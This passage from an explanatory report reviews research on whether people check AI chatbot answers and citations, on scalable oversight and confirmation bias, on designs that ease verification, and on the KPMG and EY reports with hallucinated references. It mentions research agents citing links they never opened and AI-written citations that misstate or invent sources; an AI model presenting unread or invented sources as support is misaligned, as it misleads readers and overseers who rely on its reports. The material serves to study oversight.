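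A low click rate doesn't prove that people accept everything they read, because many chats contain nothing worth checking and people may look claims up elsewhere. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used a browser extension to record both clicks and outside lookups. They gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions and a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, which gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. A button opened a Google search, and participants could also use any other source.

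Of the 199 people, 82 looked at ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 did so for none. Whether someone checked depended mostly on the person and hardly at all on the question. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. Those who checked mostly ignored the chatbot's citations: only 1% of the ordinary pages they visited were ones it had linked to.

Checking also didn't help much when the chatbot was wrong. People who visited more pages, whether ordinary websites or other AI tools, were not detectably more accurate. This may be partly because the researchers chose each wrong answer from common misleading search results, so a search could easily turn up the same mistake.

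Research agents, too, often skip reading the sources they cite. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sol opened only 16% to 30% of the links it cited.

### Do citations and warnings make people more careful?

A citation can raise trust even if nobody opens it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people rated answers with one or five citations as more trustworthy than answers with none, but five citations raised ratings no more than one did. The published statistics imply that the effect was small, with the number of citations explaining less than 1% of the variation in ratings. People also trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, so at least some of them noticed whether a citation fitted the answer.

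Citations don't seem to encourage checking either. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues showed 1,417 people in Germany AI answers about the 2024 European elections and asked which they would verify. The answers varied in topic, accuracy, cited sources and whether they carried a disclaimer. Neither disclaimers nor sources made people significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer, and highly credible sources made them less likely. People were more willing to verify answers they already doubted. The study measured intentions, and people may check less often in practice.

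A button that runs the check may work better than a warning. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested this with 477 people in a preregistered online experiment. The participants believed they were trying out a new health assistant. Each sent it one question from a list and received misinformation, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. The researchers varied two things:

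- The assistant's style was either more or less conversational.
- The page had no verification option, a small warning icon, a button that people had to click before continuing, or a button they could choose to click.

This makes eight groups, with about 60 people in each if the groups were equal. People found the misinformation more credible when the assistant was more conversational. According to Penn State's account of the study, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), the icon alone didn't lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those who had a choice clicked it. The account doesn't include the size of the drop.

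Half is far more than the few percent who follow links in ordinary use, perhaps because pressing a button takes less effort than reading a web page. But people testing a new product may also be unusually willing to try its features. Every participant received false information, so a tool that made people distrust everything would have looked just as successful. The experiment therefore can't show whether the button helped people tell true claims from false ones.

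Yazan and colleagues also found that the odds of someone agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with a warm chatbot as with a neutral one. A user may get used to a pleasant assistant over the dozens of turns in a long collaboration, but neither experiment lasted long enough to test this.

### When research makes people more confident in a wrong answer

Researchers who study scalable oversight look for ways for people to judge models that know more than they do. In an influential and encouraging 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it, apparently because they questioned the model critically.

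Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and suggest a simpler explanation for part of the gain, which is that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Consistent with this, on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong, and they did best when they sent none.

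A person and a model can get more answers right together than either would alone, even if the person never evaluates the model's answers. Suppose there are 100 yes/no questions. The person knows 40 answers and guesses the rest, which gives about 70 right. The model gets 75% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the other 60, they get 40 + 45 = 85 right.

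The advantage disappears as the model improves. If the model already gets the person's 40 questions right, the pair does exactly as well as the model alone. The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy, because harder questions may also lead to longer conversations. On the experiment's other test, which used long stories that people had no time to read in full, the number of messages had no clear relation to accuracy.

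The evidence for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, comes from a new experiment. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to judge answers by GPT-4, a 2023 model, to 48 questions about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and the invented language Lojban. For each question, the procedure was as follows:

1. The participant estimated how likely each of two possible answers was.
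2. The participant read GPT-4's answer, knowing that the model was usually but not always right. Half the participants also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to research.
3. The participant gave a new estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and gave a final one.

That is about 16 hours of research per person. At the end, participants were right 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% with them. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so someone who accepted all its answers without any research would have done about as well.

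Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research even when those answers were wrong, though their confidence rose less than it did for right answers. One explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer".

Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but research shouldn't raise people's average confidence in wrong answers. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research turns up an apparent contradiction for half of wrong answers and a tenth of right ones. Someone who weighs this correctly should become 84% confident after finding no contradiction and 38% confident after finding one. Their average confidence in wrong answers would fall from 75% to 61%. If it rises instead, people are probably reading too much into finding no contradiction, or disregarding the contradictions they do find.

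Confirmation bias is a plausible cause, but not the only one. Some participants wrote that they didn't understand the subject well enough and relied on the model's good record. Experts also judged that only 39% of GPT-4's research suggestions for the questions it got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The clinic's user would have an easier task, because looking up a patient count requires no knowledge of surgery or Lojban.

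### Designs that make checking easier

The most direct improvement is to put the evidence where the reader already is. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) showed interviewees several designs, including one in which clicking a citation opens a panel with an excerpt from the cited page. *Designing AI factual claims for "easy verification"* proposes going further, with the quotation first and the full document one step away:

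1. The model finds a primary source and answers with an exact quotation, including enough context to interpret it.
2. A simple automatic check confirms that the quotation matches the source.
3. The reader can expand the quotation into the full document, with the passage highlighted.
4. If the model draws its own inference, the page labels it as an inference and keeps the sources beside it.

For the clinic, the register's line about 5,000 patients would appear next to the claim, and "cheaper than its neighbour" would be labelled as an inference, with both costs beside it. One limitation, raised in comments on the proposal, is that people often want explanation or synthesis, which no single quotation can supply.

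This design could also strengthen confirmation bias, because a model that looks to support a claim will show the reader a passage that seems to agree with it. For important work, the proposal adds a second model that looks for evidence on both sides and quotes it. Another option, based on Chain-of-Verification, is to hide the draft from the reviewer. If the reviewer is asked "How many patients does the register list?" and writes down 5,000 before seeing the report, the report's figure can't influence the answer.

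Knor and colleagues found that people check what they already doubt, which suggests listing unresolved claims first, each with a specific reason for doubt, such as "the annual report and the register give different counts". A general warning that AI can make mistakes gives no reason to doubt one claim more than another. People also tire, and in Yazan and colleagues' experiment participants were less likely to write to the chatbot on later questions, even though there were only six. The list therefore has to be short. It also has to be fairly accurate, since at the error rates in the earlier worked example about a third of the flags would be mistakes.

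*LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) predicts that documents will come with a checklist showing which models have confirmed, for example, that the facts are accurate and the logic is consistent. This would help readers choose what to read. But a row of ticks may discourage readers from checking claims themselves, as a highly credible source does, so each tick should link to the individual claims and the evidence for them.

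### Which claims are worth a person's time?

Checking a claim by hand takes time. The two students who tested HalluHard's judge needed about five minutes for each one.

Suppose the clinic report has 200 claims, of which 10% are false. A reviewer who costs €30 an hour takes five minutes per claim and catches 80% of the false ones. The budget decision depends on 20 of the claims. A false claim among those 20 costs the clinic €2,000 on average, and a false claim elsewhere costs €20. All these figures except the five minutes are invented. If 2 of these 20 claims and 18 of the others are false, the expected costs are as follows.

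| What the reviewer checks | Time | Cost of checking | Cost of remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | €0 | €4,360 | €4,360 |
| 20 claims at random | 1 h 40 min | €50 | €4,011 | €4,061 |
| The 20 important claims | 1 h 40 min | €50 | €1,160 | €1,210 |
| All 200 claims | 16 h 40 min | €500 | €872 | €1,372 |

More generally, a check is worth its cost *c* when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

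where *p* is the chance that the claim is false, *d* is the chance that the reviewer notices, and *L* is the loss if nobody does. Here *c* is €2.50, so a claim is worth checking if an error in it would cost more than about €31.

Checking only the important claims costs the least, but how much it saves depends on choosing them correctly. If the reviewer checks an ordinary claim in place of one of the 20, the expected total rises to about €1,368, almost the same as for checking everything. The clinic's patient count is easy to leave out because it looks like background information. A dependency map would help by showing that the recommendation depends on the count.

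Cheaper checks also change which strategy is best. If showing a passage beside each claim cuts the checking time to one minute per claim without lowering the catch rate, checking all 200 claims costs €100 and the total falls to €972, compared with €1,170 for checking only the important ones.

Random sampling is a poor way to find particular errors. In this example, the reviewer has nearly a one in five chance of checking 20 claims and finding nothing wrong. Random sampling is much better for showing that a whole draft is unreliable.

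### The KPMG report

In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a report on how companies use AI to serve customers. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined the report's 45 citations and found that only five cited real sources accurately. Another 28 matched a real source but had a paraphrased title or invented details, and 12 were too vague or garbled to trace.

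GPTZero also compared the 33 traceable sources with the case studies that cited them. It judged that 12 supported the text, 7 partly supported it and 14 did not. For example, the report appears to cite a 2019 press release as evidence that a Japanese railway uses AI agents, but the release doesn't mention AI. In a source about the Dutch telecoms company KPN, the "agents" are human employees.

GPTZero sells a tool for finding such errors, so it has an interest in publicizing them, but it isn't the only source for the main findings. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* says the Financial Times verified the errors, and that UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what the report said about them. KPMG took the report off its website, according to *KPMG pulls report on AI usage due to apparent hallucinations* (2026).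 The evidence about how the errors arose is weaker. GPTZero infers from the pattern of mistakes that an AI tool wrote the citations, and it only suspects that nobody at KPMG checked them.

EY Canada had the same problem as KPMG. AB magazine, published by the accountancy body ACCA, reports that EY Canada recalled a 2025 report in May 2026 after an investigation found hallucinations in up to 60% of its references. The report also contradicted itself in a way that a reviewer could have caught without opening any sources. Its summary valued the whole market for loyalty points at over $200 billion, with 30% to 50% of the points unused, but later pages valued the unused points alone at over $200 billion.

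The KPMG report was public for about eight months before the investigation appeared in June 2026. By then, trade publications and a major Czech newspaper had covered the report, and GPTZero found ChatGPT and Gemini citing it. As with the invented eye condition, a verifier that treated a well-known publisher as a reliable source could have accepted the report's false claims.

GPTZero found that 40 of the 45 titles were wrong, so a small sample would have been enough to reveal a problem. A reviewer who looked up three citations at random would have had less than a one in a thousand chance of finding all three titles correct. At five minutes each, this would have taken 15 minutes. But if the reviewer had then corrected only the titles, the false case studies would have remained, with citations that looked more reliable than before.
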